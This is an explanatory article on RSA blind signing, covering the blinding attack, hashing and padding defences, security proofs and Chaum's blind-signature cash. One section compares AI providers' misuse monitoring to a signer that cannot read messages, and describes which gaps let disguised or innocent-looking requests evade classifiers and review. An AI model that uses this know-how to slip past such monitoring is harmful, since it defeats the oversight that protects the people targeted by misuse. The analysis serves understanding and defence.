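# Blind Signing and AI Services That Cannot Read What They Process

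## Digital signatures, oracles and how AI providers monitor use

Blind signing means signing a message without being able to read it. The term comes from cryptography, where the signer is usually a computer that holds a secret key. Blind signing can be an attack or a useful tool. In the attack, a requester disguises a message that the signer would refuse to sign, gets a signature on the disguised version, and then removes the disguise to leave a valid signature on the original message. When blind signing is used as a tool, the signer agrees beforehand to sign messages it cannot read, usually to protect someone's privacy.

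Some companies that run AI services (providers) are now in a similar position to the signer. A provider normally watches for people who use its service to write malware, send spam or plan violence, but some services process requests that the provider cannot read, does not keep, or reads without understanding their purpose. What can go wrong depends on what reading the requests was meant to achieve. A signer reads a message to decide whether to sign it, whereas an AI provider reads requests for several reasons and at several times, and can lose the ability to do some of this reading while keeping the rest.

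### Signing with RSA

A digital signature is data attached to a message that lets anyone check who signed it and whether it has been altered since. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification, each signer has a private key, which produces signatures and must be kept secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have and use to check them. A recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, so the signer cannot easily disown the message later. Software updates, email and money transfers all rely on digital signatures.

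RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, takes its name from the initials of Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, published in 1978. It works in arithmetic modulo n: after each calculation one divides by a fixed number n and keeps only the remainder, much as a twelve-hour clock turns 9 + 5 into 2. The public key consists of n and an exponent e. The private key is another exponent, d. The message first becomes a number m between 0 and n − 1. To sign it, the signer computes

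s = m^d mod n

and anyone with the public key accepts s as the signature if

s^e = m mod n.

For example, a toy key could have n = 3233 (61 × 53), e = 17 and d = 2753. To sign the message 1752, the signer raises it to the power 2753, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder, 2, as the signature. Checking it takes a minute by hand: 2^17 is 131,072, and subtracting 40 × 3233 = 129,320 leaves 1752, the message.

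The two exponents undo each other because Rivest and colleagues choose them as a pair. Subtract 1 from each of the two primes and multiply: 60 × 52 = 3120. The product of e and d must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by that number, and it does, since 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1. A theorem of Euler and Fermat guarantees that any number sharing no factor with 3233, raised to the power 3120, gives 1 modulo 3233. Signing and then checking raises m to the power 46,801. Fifteen blocks of 3120 each contribute a factor of 1, and a single m remains. (Numbers that do share a factor with n also come out right, by a slightly different argument.)

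Anyone who can split n into its two primes can repeat this calculation and find d, so the scheme's security depends on how hard n is to factor. 3233 is easy to factor, but real keys are hundreds of digits long. Rivest and colleagues recommended 200 digits, and AQtive Guard's *Weak cryptography keys*, a security vendor's guide, now puts the minimum at 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits.

In practice, signers first run the message through a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a fixed-length output called the message digest. They then apply the rule to the digest instead of the message. According to NIST's *Cryptographic hash function*, an approved hash function should be one-way, meaning nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given digest, and collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. With these properties, the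 digest works as a fingerprint of the message.

Hashing a message before signing it saves effort on long documents and also prevents a kind of forgery. In the toy example, checking a signature was far easier than making one, which lets a cheat work backwards. The cheat picks 2 as the signature, raises it to the power 17 as the check does, gets 1752 in that example's arithmetic, and claims that the signer signed 1752. The signature passes the check, and the cheat never needed the private key. With hashing, 1752 would have to be the digest of an actual message, and one-wayness stops the cheat from finding one. One-wayness also means that a device that receives and signs only a digest cannot recover the message, so it has to trust whoever did the hashing.

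### Oracles and forgeries

In cryptography, an oracle is a box that answers queries without revealing the secret it uses to answer them. A signing oracle returns a signature on any value a requester submits. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) defines security against an attacker with access to a signing oracle. The attacker chooses which messages to submit and can use the signatures it receives to choose the next ones. The paper's example of a signer exposed to this attack is a notary public, who must sign more or less arbitrary documents on demand. The notary needs to know that no one can use signatures on harmless documents, however many, to forge a signature on a harmful one.

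A forgery is a valid signature on a message that the signer never knowingly signed. Goldwasser and colleagues are strict about the boundary. Someone who submits a message to the real signer and receives a signature on that very message has forged nothing, however much the signer may regret it later. They also rank the ways a scheme can fail:

- In a total break, the attacker works out the private key.
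- In a universal forgery, the attacker finds some other efficient way to sign anything at all.
- In a selective forgery, the attacker obtains a signature on one particular message picked in advance.
- In an existential forgery, the attacker ends up with a signature on some message or other, possibly a meaningless one.

The trick with 2 and 1752 is an existential forgery, which may be only a nuisance. Selective forgery is much worse, and anyone with a signing oracle for unhashed RSA can do it, because multiplying the signatures on two numbers gives the signature on their product. The blinding attack relies on this property. The attacker never learns the private key d, so keeping it secret does not prevent the attack.

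### How providers monitor use

A hosted AI model is an oracle in a loose sense. Users send queries and receive answers without seeing the model's weights, the numbers it uses to produce those answers. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and providers also look for misuse through automated checks, stored records and human review, which together are called provider-side monitoring. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all published accounts of their monitoring. All three broadly combine checks on each exchange, analysis across many exchanges, human review of doubtful cases, and penalties for misuse.

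The checks on each exchange run in real time. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses classifiers, which are versions of Claude prompted or specially trained to detect particular kinds of violation. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), several can run at once alongside the main conversation. If one detects a possible attempt to produce malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer altogether. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models and others to businesses through its Azure cloud, also filters prompts and responses in real time. Such a check needs the full, readable text for as long as the exchange lasts, but it does not need a stored copy or the user's identity.

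Checking messages one at a time can miss misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that a single message may look harmless when the conversation around it does not. Providers therefore also analyze stored records across requests and accounts. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries together, which can expose an automated influence operation whose requests would each pass if checked separately. Microsoft scores customers on how often its classifiers find harmful content, how severe that content is, and whether the behavior looks deliberate. Repeated attempts to get around the safeguards are one sign that it is.

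These two methods need different data. Microsoft could compute part of its score from a running count of alarms, without any stored text. But a campaign made entirely of innocent-looking requests sets off no alarms, so a provider has to compare the requests themselves to find it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days for this reason, because espionage and data extortion campaigns may surface only when classifiers can look across many requests. Whatever the method, the provider must also be able to link related requests, normally by account.

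Some leads don't depend on the content of customers' messages. Anthropic watches social media and hacker forums, and compares an account's activity with typical usage to find unusual spikes. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes how the company acts on reports from users and other outsiders. A provider that cannot read what its customers send can still get leads like these, though they are harder to confirm.

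Human reviewers do most of the confirming. At OpenAI, trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation by looking at the exchange itself, the surrounding conversation and the person's behavior over time. OpenAI uses human review because, it says, automated systems may pick up a signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. At Microsoft, another AI model reviews flagged material by default, and authorized employees step in when that model is unavailable or not confident enough. Anthropic restricts review of retained data to a small group of approved reviewers and logs every access in a form they cannot alter. Human review therefore needs more than any other part of the system, because the text must be readable, still stored some time after the event, and accompanied by its context. Microsoft lets some customers with highly sensitive data opt out of storage and human review, warning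 that detection may then be less accurate but not saying by how much.

Once a provider decides that a user has broken its rules, it may respond with anything from a warning to closing the account. OpenAI also bans other accounts of the same user and notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Microsoft typically emails the customer first and allows a chance to explain. A provider can take action with only a verdict and an account to apply it to, but to act fairly it also needs evidence that someone can review again if the user appeals.

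Mistaken bans are common enough for this to matter. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, roughly one for every nine or ten appeals. The ban total is a poor guide to how much misuse Anthropic finds by reading prompts. It includes bans for breaking the terms of service and the rules on which countries may use Claude, and a company can detect many of those breaches without reading any prompts.

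### Text, record and purpose

Since these layers need different things, "the provider cannot see the request" can describe three quite different situations.

An AI provider may be unable to read the text its model processes, like a signer who receives a disguised message. This happens with private inference, which runs a model while keeping the user's words from the company operating it. Unless someone builds checks into the protected part of the system, every layer of monitoring that depends on content fails at once. The provider is left with the account, the volume and timing of its traffic, and tips from outside.

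An AI provider may have access to a text but keep no record of it. Many business customers buy zero data retention (ZDR), a commitment not to store prompts and responses after processing a request. Real-time classifiers still run, and the service still refuses blatantly harmful requests, but the provider loses the ability to compare one request with another. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually, while some of the most serious risks become clear only when several are viewed together. The provider also loses human review, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review and legally required reporting.

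A provider may also have both the text and the record and still not understand the purpose. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts in a covert influence operation that asked ChatGPT to extract usernames from text, put links to X or YouTube in front of them, remove hyperlinks and format the results for worksheets. The accounts didn't encrypt or disguise anything, but office workers make the same requests every day, so a classifier that blocked them would be useless. The purpose was visible elsewhere in the record, because the accounts also asked ChatGPT to write and polish work reports that revealed some of the operation's security considerations.

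A fuller record of use does not always reveal a user's purpose. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work. A provider can therefore have a complete record of how its own model was used in a scheme and never see the rest. OpenAI also reports that other actors pass off threats as routine research, in which case the text itself is meant to mislead.

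The monitoring gap is the misuse that a provider misses but would detect if it could read, keep and understand requests. Ban counts cannot measure it because they include only the misuse that the provider caught. No single fix would close the whole gap. Access to the plain text would let classifiers work again where encryption had blocked them, but it would not help in the worksheet case, where OpenAI already had the plain text.

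## How the RSA blinding attack works

The blinding attack lets a requester obtain a valid RSA signature on a message that the signer would refuse to sign. The requester needs the public key, one signing request and a little arithmetic. The attack works against textbook RSA, in which the signer applies its private exponent directly to whatever number it receives, without hashing it first.

### Multiplying signatures

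Raising a product to a power gives the same result as raising each factor to that power and then multiplying. Signing in RSA means raising a number to the power d, so for any two messages m1 and m2

(m1 · m2)^d = m1^d · m2^d mod n

Multiplying two signatures therefore gives the signature on the product of the two messages. This is RSA's multiplicative property.

With the toy key from the previous section (n = 3233, e = 17, d = 2753), the signature on 1752 is 2 and the signature on 1211 is 3, because 2^17 and 3^17 leave remainders of 1752 and 1211 when divided by 3233. The product of the two messages leaves a remainder of 824, so the signature on 824 should be 2 × 3 = 6, and 6^17 does leave a remainder of 824. Anyone who holds the first two signatures can work out the third without the private key.

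A forger can also use division. In *Some Variations on RSA Signatures & their Security*, de Jonge and Chaum point out that a signature on M also yields signatures on its inverse (the number that gives 1 when multiplied by M) and on −M. A forger who has signatures on a few messages can then sign any product of those messages, their inverses and their negatives, using each as often as necessary.

A requester who wants a signature on 65 and expects a refusal could therefore ask for signatures on 5 and 13 and multiply them. But this takes two requests, and the signer has to find both factors acceptable. Blinding takes only one request, because the requester chooses the other factor to be one whose signature they already know. They can do this with the backwards trick from the previous section. Any number r is the signature on r^e, and multiplying another message by r^e disguises it.

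### Adding and removing the disguise

The attack has four steps:

1. The requester picks a random number r, the blinding factor, that shares no factor with n, and computes r^e mod n with the public exponent.
2. The requester multiplies the refused message m by this number and submits x = m · r^e mod n.
3. The signer signs x as it would any other number, and returns x^d = m^d · r^(ed) = m^d · r mod n. The exponents e and d cancel, so r comes out as itself.
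4. The requester divides by r, which leaves m^d, the signature on m.

Dividing modulo n means multiplying by the inverse of r. Euclid's algorithm finds the inverse quickly, even for numbers hundreds of digits long.

In this example, the refused message is 65 and the blinding factor is 7. The requester computes 7^17 mod n, which is 2369, and multiplies it by 65. The product, 153,985, reduces to 2034 mod n, and the requester submits that. The signer raises 2034 to the power 2753 mod n and returns 883. The inverse of 7 is 462, since 7 × 462 = 3234, one more than n. The requester multiplies 883 by 462 to get 407,946, which reduces to 588 mod n. Since 588^17 mod n is 65, 588 is a valid signature on the message the signer would have refused.

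Textbook RSA allows only one valid signature per message, so the signer would also have produced 588 if it had agreed to sign 65. Someone checking the signature can't tell whether the requester got it directly or through blinding.

### Why the signer cannot tell

A signer that inspects every request and refuses 65 on sight would still sign 2034. The same number could have come from a requester who wanted a signature on 1096 and chose 2998 as the blinding factor:

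| | Message 65 | Message 1096 |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding factor r | 7 | 2998 |
| r^17 mod 3233 | 2369 | 2521 |
| Value submitted | 2034 | 2034 |
| Signer's reply | 883 | 883 |
| Signature after dividing by r | 588 | 10 |

The signer sees only the submitted value and its own reply, which are the same in both columns.

There is nothing special about 1096. For any message m' that shares no factor with n, exactly one blinding factor turns it into 2034:

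r' = (2034 / m')^d mod n

The signer knows d, so it can compute this factor for any message it suspects, but it learns nothing by doing so because every candidate message has one. The toy example has 3120 candidates. If the requester draws r at random from all the possible values, each candidate is equally likely to produce 2034, so the signer knows no more about the message after seeing 2034 than it did before. More computing power would not help the signer, because this secrecy, unlike the security of RSA itself, does not depend on any problem being hard.

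The argument does not cover the remaining 113 numbers below 3233, which share a factor with 3233. With a real key these numbers hardly matter, because finding one by chance would mean finding one of the secret primes.

The requester needs a fresh random r for each request. If two requests use the same r, the signer can divide one submitted value by the other, which cancels the blinding factor and leaves the ratio of the two messages. If the requester picks r from a short list, the signer can try every entry and see whether any of them produces a sensible message.

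The signer's records don't help it identify the request afterwards either. Suppose someone presents 65 with the signature 588, and the signer looks for the matching request. Dividing its old reply 883 by 588 gives 7, a valid blinding factor. But dividing any other recorded reply by 588 also gives a valid blinding factor, so the signer can't tell which request was for 65.

### From 1982 to the padding standards

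Researchers described attacks of this kind less than five years after Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published RSA. In October 1982, Davida, at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, and DeMillo and Merritt, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, each issued a report on "chosen signature cryptanalysis". Denning's Purdue University report, *Signature Protocols for RSA and Other Public-Key Cryptosystems*, is dated 1 November 1982. Denning published on the subject again in *Communications of the ACM* in 1984. Coron, Naccache and Stern write in *On the Security of RSA Padding* that most later techniques for forging RSA signatures build on Davida's observation. In the same years, Chaum was using the same algebra to protect privacy, with the signer's consent.

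An obvious defence is to sign only numbers that look like proper messages. De Jonge and Chaum call these "valid messages" and call the structure that distinguishes them "redundancy". Suppose that every valid message must begin with 100 zero bits. A blinded message is effectively a random number, so it would have a one in 2^100 chance of passing. The backwards trick fails for the same reason, as a cheat would need about 2^99 attempts to produce a valid message.

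Requiring valid messages to begin with zeros stops forgeries on random numbers, but a forger can still combine valid messages by multiplying them. A number that begins with zeros is just a small number, and many small numbers are products of even smaller ones. With the 800-bit modulus that de Jonge and Chaum use for illustration, any number below 2^700 is valid. A forger can multiply two signed 300-bit messages to get a valid message of at most 600 bits, and multiply their signatures to get its signature. Putting the zeros at the end doesn't prevent this either. A forger with signatures on a·2^100, b·2^100 and 2^100 can multiply the first two signatures and divide by the third to get a signature on a·b·2^100.

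De Jonge and Chaum's *Attacks on Some RSA Signatures* (1986) showed that forgers could defeat both kinds of padding for messages of their own choice, so a signer has to consider the kind of redundancy as well as the amount. Girault and Misarsky's *Selective Forgery of RSA Signatures Using Redundancy* (1997) extended the attacks to any fixed padding shorter than half the length of the modulus.

In 1999, Coron, Naccache and Stern showed that signatures could be forged in a similar way under two international standards, ISO/IEC 9796-1 and 9796-2. The standards body withdrew the first and amended the second to require longer digests. Attacking the amended version at first took at least 2^61 operations, but in 2009 Coron, Naccache and colleagues refined the method and computed a practical forgery. These were existential forgeries, so the attackers could not freely choose the message. They still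 show how hard it is to tell by inspection whether a message format eliminates RSA's multiplicative structure.

### Signing and decrypting with one key

RSA can encrypt as well as sign. A sender encrypts a message m by computing m^e with the recipient's public key, and the recipient recovers it by raising the result to the power d. A textbook RSA signer performs the same operation on any number it receives. If the recipient uses one key pair for both jobs, someone who intercepts an encrypted message can submit it for signing and get back the decrypted message.

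Suppose someone encrypts the secret number 65 and sends it to the owner of the toy key. The encrypted form is 65^17 reduced by the key's modulus, which is 2790, and an eavesdropper copies it. Submitting 2790 for signature would return 65, but the owner might recognize the result as a private message and withhold it. So the eavesdropper first blinds 2790 by multiplying it by 2369, the encrypted form of 7, and reducing the product to 1258. The owner signs 1258 and returns 455, which is meaningless to anyone but the eavesdropper, who divides it by 7 to get 65.

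The attack also works in reverse. A service that decrypts any number and returns the raw result will sign any message a requester submits in place of an encrypted text. Hashing before signing prevents requesters from using a signing service to decrypt, because the service then applies d only to digests, but it does not protect a decryption service that returns raw results. Using separate keys for signing and decryption prevents both attacks, even if the owner makes mistakes elsewhere. NIST's signature standard accordingly forbids using an RSA signing key pair for other purposes.

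At the Crypto conference in 1985, Desmedt and Odlyzko described an attack that needs access to the key's owner only for a while. The attacker has the owner decrypt some carefully chosen texts, and can then decrypt further texts without the owner's help. In the signature version, the attacker works out the signatures on small primes such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, and can then sign any product of those primes by multiplying their signatures together. Collecting these signatures takes many requests, whereas blinding takes one request to the signer for each forgery.

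### Hashing, padding and who does them

By 1986 de Jonge and Chaum could describe the most successful defence as well-known folklore. The signer signs the message's digest, H(m), instead of the message itself:

s = H(m)^d mod n

The requester can still multiply a message by r^e and submit the product, but the signer now hashes the product before signing it. Suppose, for the toy key, that the digest of 2034 is 1211. The signer returns 3, the signature on 1211. The requester divides by 7 as before and gets 1386, a correct signature on the number 1776. To use it, the requester needs a document whose digest is 1776. A search would soon find one with numbers this small, but such a search is infeasible with a real hash function.

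For the unblinding to give the signature on 65, the digest of the product would have to equal the digest of 65 multiplied by r^e:

H(m · r^e) = H(m) · r^e mod n

A sound hash function does not preserve the multiplicative relation between messages that the attack relies on. Because the function is also one-way, the requester cannot feasibly hash the refused message, blind the digest, and then find a document whose digest is the blinded number. Raising to the power d is still multiplicative, but the requester can no longer make the signer apply d to a number of the requester's choosing.

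De Jonge and Chaum warn that the attack would work again if the hash function were itself multiplicative. The length of the digest also matters, because short numbers break up into small factors more often than long ones. Michels, Stadler and Sun demonstrated this in *On the Security of Some Variants of the RSA Signature Scheme* (1998), using a relative of RSA designed by Boyd that signed 160-bit digests. They searched for a $1,000,000 check whose digest was a product of six small numbers, and then for six $1 checks whose digests were each divisible by one of those numbers. Someone who got a customer to sign the six $1 checks could compute the customer's signature on the $1,000,000 check. Each search took about a day or less on a server of the time.

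RSA signers therefore pad the digest, or use a hash function with a longer output, so that the number they sign is about as long as n. De Jonge and Chaum had also tried to avoid the problem with a new signature formula that was not multiplicative. Michels and colleagues broke that formula as well, using two chosen messages, provided that messages could be of any length and contained no redundancy.

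All of this protects the signer only if the signer does the hashing. In practice, a separate device called a hardware security module often holds the private key, and another program hashes the document and sends the device a number to sign. If the device signs that number unchanged, the requester can blind the digest as before. If the device adds the padding itself, simple blinding fails, because a blinded number is about as long as n and leaves no room for padding. But the requester can still send the unblinded digest of the refused document, which the device cannot distinguish from the digest of a harmless one. To refuse a message, the signer has to receive it in readable form, decide whether to sign it, and hash that same message itself.

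OpenNET's *Метод атаки, значительно сокращающий ресурсы для подделки цифровых подписей RSA* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes an attack on devices that sign numbers chosen by their callers. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, developed the attack, which forges signatures without factoring n or recovering the private key. For a 1,024-bit key, it needs about four billion signing requests. The main computation then took five months on a university cluster, or 1,380 years on one processor core, whereas factoring the key would take 500,000 to a million core-years. As with Desmedt and Odlyzko's method, the attacker makes the requests first and chooses what to forge later.

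In November, Google DeepMind and academic cryptographers repeated the forgery with two AI agents in under four days, using 391 core-years of computing. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that the agents used the same key as the San Diego team, but with a software simulation of the signing device and a test target known in advance. The work also covers a common padding format, PKCS#1 v1.5, which stops making the attack harder once the caller controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes in the padded block. The researchers did not carry out a complete forgery for that case. The attack does not apply to a device that hashes the message itself.

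### What the security proofs assume

A proof is stronger evidence of security than resistance to every known attack, and hashed RSA has a conditional one. Bellare and Rogaway gave it in 1993 for a version called full-domain hash, in which digests range over the numbers up to n. Dodis, Haitner and Tentes (2011) set out its two assumptions in *On the Instantiability of Hash-and-Sign RSA Signatures*. The first is that nobody without the private key can feasibly find the e-th root of a random number modulo n, meaning the number that gives it when raised to the power e. The second is that the hash function behaves like a truly random function whose values everyone, including the attacker, can look up.

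The proof uses any successful forger to find e-th roots. Suppose you want the e-th root of some number y and have a forger but not the private key. You answer the forger's requests for signatures and digests yourself. Whenever the forger asks for the digest of a message, you pick a random s and give s^e as the digest. It looks random, and if the forger then asks for a signature on that message, you can supply s. For one message, chosen at random, you give y instead. If the forger forges a signature on that message, that signature is the root of y. By the first assumption nobody can find such roots, so no efficient forger can exist. The proof rules out blinding and every other attack that uses multiplication, as long as the attacker treats the hash function as a random one.

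The backwards trick began as a way of cheating, but in this proof it supplies the signatures. Blinding is also useful in both attacks and proofs. If some method could find the roots of only one number in a hundred, an attacker could blind a difficult number repeatedly until the result was one the method could solve, then remove the blinding to get the original number's root. So the problem cannot be easy for a sizable share of numbers and hard for the rest. Rivest and Kaliski, in *RSA Problem*, call this a "double-edged sword" because it supports security proofs but also helps attackers who can get other numbers decrypted.

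Both assumptions leave gaps. In the proof, a forgery reveals the root of y only if the forger picks the one message whose digest is y. If the forger looks up 2^60 digests, that happens about once in 2^60 runs, even if the forger always succeeds. Coron later improved the odds to one in the number of signatures the forger requests, but that number can still be large. Bernstein (2008), in *Proving tight security for Rabin–Williams signatures*, concludes that most such proofs "merely limit the devastation, without actually ruling it out". Some related schemes have stronger proofs, including RSA with random bits added to each message before hashing.

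The second assumption is literally false, since a real hash function is a fixed, public procedure. Dodis and colleagues note that the usual requirements for hash functions, such as collision resistance, are not enough to replace this assumption in the proof. They also show that a broad class of proof techniques, including all those then known for RSA-based signatures, needs the assumption when the number of signatures is unlimited. If the signer fixes a maximum number in advance, Dodis and colleagues can construct a hash function for which a proof works. They knew of no significant attack on full-domain hashing with the popular hash functions, so confidence in the method rests partly on experience.

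The first assumption came under scrutiny in late 2026. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that Google DeepMind's attacks had left 2,048-bit keys secure. But on 30 November Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was reviewing claims that someone had broken 2,048-bit RSA encryption, according to Tangermann's *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (2026). On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, according to KBY Technologies' *OpenAI and Anthropic Cryptography Statement* (2026). If finding roots modulo n became easy, attackers could forge hashed signatures without asking the signer for anything.

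### What the signer loses

The blinding attack needs no such breakthrough. The signer's computer raised 2034 to the power 2753, as it was built to do. The requester who obtained 588 knows no more about d than before, and n is no easier to factor. To get another refused message signed, the requester has to go back to the signer, who can end the attack by refusing all requests or by starting to hash messages before signing them.

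However, the signer can no longer enforce its refusal to sign 65, because it checks only the numbers it receives and never receives 65. A bank or court that receives 65 with the signature 588 will conclude that the holder of the key approved the message. The signer cannot disprove this with the signature, which is identical to the one it would have made by signing 65 directly, or with its records, which are consistent with every message.

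## Blind signatures: signing unread messages on purpose

In the early 1980s, while other cryptographers were reporting blinding as an attack, David Chaum proposed using it to make payments private. Electronic payments normally give whoever runs the system a record of who paid whom, when and how much. In *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments*, Chaum (1983) warned that such systems could affect both personal privacy and the criminal use of payments. He wanted a design that addressed both concerns, although they seem to conflict. His solution was for a bank to sign electronic money without seeing it.

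### A coin from withdrawal to deposit

Chaum's *Security Without Identification* explains the idea with an envelope lined with carbon paper. You seal a blank slip of paper in the envelope and take it to the bank. The bank deducts a dollar from your account and stamps the outside of the envelope with a mark that means "worth one dollar", and the carbon paper copies the mark onto the slip. Later you open the envelope and spend the slip at a shop. When the shop brings it to the bank, the bank recognizes its own mark and pays. But the bank stamped many envelopes that day, and it can't tell which one held this slip.

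In the electronic version the slip is a random number, the envelope is a blinding factor and the stamp is an RSA signature. Suppose Alice withdraws a one-dollar coin and spends it at Bob's shop. In the form that Chaum, Fiat and Naor (1990), in *Untraceable Electronic Cash*, use as their starting point, the coin goes through these steps:

1. Alice's computer picks a long random number x as the coin's serial number and hashes it to get H(x).
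2. It picks a blinding factor r and sends the bank B = H(x) · r^e mod n, along with proof that the request comes from Alice's account.
3. The bank deducts one dollar from the account and returns B^d = H(x)^d · r mod n.
4. Alice's computer divides by r. The coin is the number x together with its signature, C = H(x)^d mod n.
5. Alice sends x and C to Bob, who uses the bank's public key to check that C^e = H(x) mod n.
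6. Bob immediately forwards the coin to the bank. The bank repeats his check, makes sure that x is not on its list of spent coins, adds it to the list and credits Bob's account.

The bank knows that Alice withdrew a dollar and that Bob deposited one, but it can't tell whether they were the same dollar. Because of the blinding, the numbers fit every possible pairing of withdrawals and deposits equally well. If a thousand customers withdrew a dollar that day, Bob's coin could have come from any of them. Even if Bob shares his records, the bank can't narrow it down.

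In the previous section, hashing protected the signer only if the signer did it. Here Alice does the hashing, and the bank signs whatever number she sends. The checks in steps 5 and 6 protect the bank by accepting a signature as money only if it matches the hash of the serial number presented with it. Without the hash, Alice could withdraw two coins and multiply them together to get a third one free.

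Chaum's early design used a repeated pattern instead of a hash. A valid note number had 200 digits, and the second half was a scrambled copy of the first. Without the scrambling, the number would equal its first half multiplied by 10^100 + 1, and it could be forged by the same multiplying and dividing that works against padding with zeros.

### Blindness and one-more unforgeability

Alice needs blindness, meaning that the bank can't connect the coin to her withdrawal. The bank needs one-more unforgeability, meaning that customers can't end up with more coins than they paid for. Cryptographers define each guarantee as a game against a cheating party. Lysyanskaya's *Security Analysis of RSA-BSSA* (PKC 2023) defines both games for schemes in which the requester sends one message and the signer sends one reply.

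The usual definition of forgery does not work for blind signatures, because a blind signer doesn't know which messages it has signed. Pointcheval and Stern therefore proposed counting signatures instead. In the strong version that is now standard, the game goes as follows:

1. The signer generates a key pair and gives the requester the public key.
2. The requester submits as many values as it likes, choosing each one after seeing the earlier replies, and the signer signs them all. Call the number of requests ℓ.
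3. The requester produces a list of messages with signatures, and wins if at least ℓ + 1 different pairs on the list are valid.

A scheme has strong one-more unforgeability if every efficient requester's chance of winning is negligible, meaning it shrinks extremely fast as keys get longer. "Strong" means that two different signatures on the same message count as two pairs.

In the blindness game, the signer is the cheat:

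1. The signer chooses a public key, by any method it likes, and two messages.
2. A referee acts as an honest requester. It blinds both messages and submits them in an order decided by a coin toss.
3. The signer replies to both, and the referee removes the blinding. If both signatures are valid, the referee shows them to the signer. If either one fails, the signer sees neither.
4. The signer guesses in which order the referee submitted the messages.

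A random guess is right half the time. The scheme is blind if no efficient signer can beat that by more than a negligible amount. The referee has to withhold both signatures when one fails, because otherwise the signer could answer one request correctly, answer the other with nonsense, and see which message came back signed.

In *Anonymous credentials*, the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that several older blind versions of Schnorr signatures, another common type, fail the counting game when an attacker runs many signing sessions at once. Those protocols need several messages per session, and the attacker can interleave messages from different sessions. A blind RSA session has only one request and one reply, so an attacker can't interleave messages this way.

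### What the 2023 analysis proves

Lysyanskaya's paper analyzes RSA-BSSA, a scheme by Denis, Jacobs and Wood. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has since adopted it. RSA-BSSA applies Chaum's method to RSA-PSS, a widely used signature format that pads the hashed message with random data. The requester does the padding, then blinds the result.

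Lysyanskaya proves that the scheme has strong one-more unforgeability under two assumptions. One is that the hash functions behave like random functions, as in the proof for ordinary hashed RSA. The other is the one-more-RSA assumption, in which an attacker receives random numbers as challenges and can ask a helper for the e-th root of any number it chooses. The assumption is that no efficient attacker can find the e-th roots of more challenges than the number of requests it made.

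The proof turns any successful forger into such an attacker. When the forger hashes a message, the attacker answers with a value built from one of its challenges. When the forger asks for a blind signature, the attacker passes the request to the helper. If the forger gets ℓ + 1 signatures from ℓ requests, the attacker has ℓ + 1 roots from ℓ uses of the helper.

The proof for ordinary hashed signatures needs no helper, because whoever runs it can prepare the signatures in advance. They can't do this for a blinded request, because they don't know which digest is inside. Blind RSA therefore rests on a stronger assumption than ordinary RSA signatures do. But the proof loses very little, because the attacker succeeds as often as the forger, apart from a small allowance for hash collisions.

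Blindness depends on how the signer made its key. In a proper RSA key, e shares no factor with (p − 1)(q − 1), where p and q are the two secret primes, so r^e can take every possible value and the blinded message is random. If a dishonest signer chooses primes for which e does share a factor, r^e can take only some of those values, and the blinded message can reveal something about the original.

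For example, take e = 3 and work modulo 7. The cubes of 1 to 6 leave only the remainders 1 and 6, so multiplying by a cube can turn a digest of 2 into 2 or 5, and a digest of 3 into 3 or 4. A signer who receives 5 and has narrowed the digest to 2 or 3 can tell it was 2. In a real attack, the signer builds n from secret primes that limit the remainders of e-th powers in the same way, then examines the submitted value modulo one of them.

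Lysyanskaya shows that this attack breaks the blindness of an earlier scheme, in which the requester blinds a plain hash of the message, as Alice did above. Bellare, Namprempre, Pointcheval and Semanko had proved that scheme secure, but under an older definition that assumed an honestly generated key.

A signer who cheats in this way can't deliver the signature. Modulo 7, only 1 and 6 have cube roots, so the signer can't produce a valid signature on 2 or 3. The digests it can sign all look alike after blinding. The requester will notice the invalid signature, but only after the signer has seen the blinded value. This hardly matters for a coin, because the serial number is random and Alice can discard it and pick another. But a voter who submits a blinded "yes" or "no" may already have revealed the vote. Lysyanskaya calls a scheme that is safe for random, disposable messages a "blind token"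 scheme, and proves that the earlier scheme is one.

RSA-BSSA's random padding makes this attack harder. Lysyanskaya doesn't present a working attack on the basic version, but can't prove it blind, because a dishonest signer might recover enough of the padding to test its two candidate messages. Blindness can be proved if the signer publishes a proof that e is sound, or if the requester adds a random string to the message before hashing it, so that the digest reveals nothing about the message. The February 2022 draft of the standard adds the random string. Messages that are already long and random, such as serial numbers, don't need it.

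Anyone who builds a large quantum computer or finds a fast way to take roots modulo n will be able to forge coins, but if the bank made its key properly, they still won't be able to tell who withdrew the old ones. Lysyanskaya expects signers to replace their keys after weeks rather than years, which also limits the damage from forgery. In *A Gentle Introduction to Blind signatures*, Bhardwaj (2025) reviews possible replacements for RSA based on problems believed to be hard even for quantum computers. Researchers published the first lattice-based replacement in 2010.

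### How a signer that cannot read stays safe

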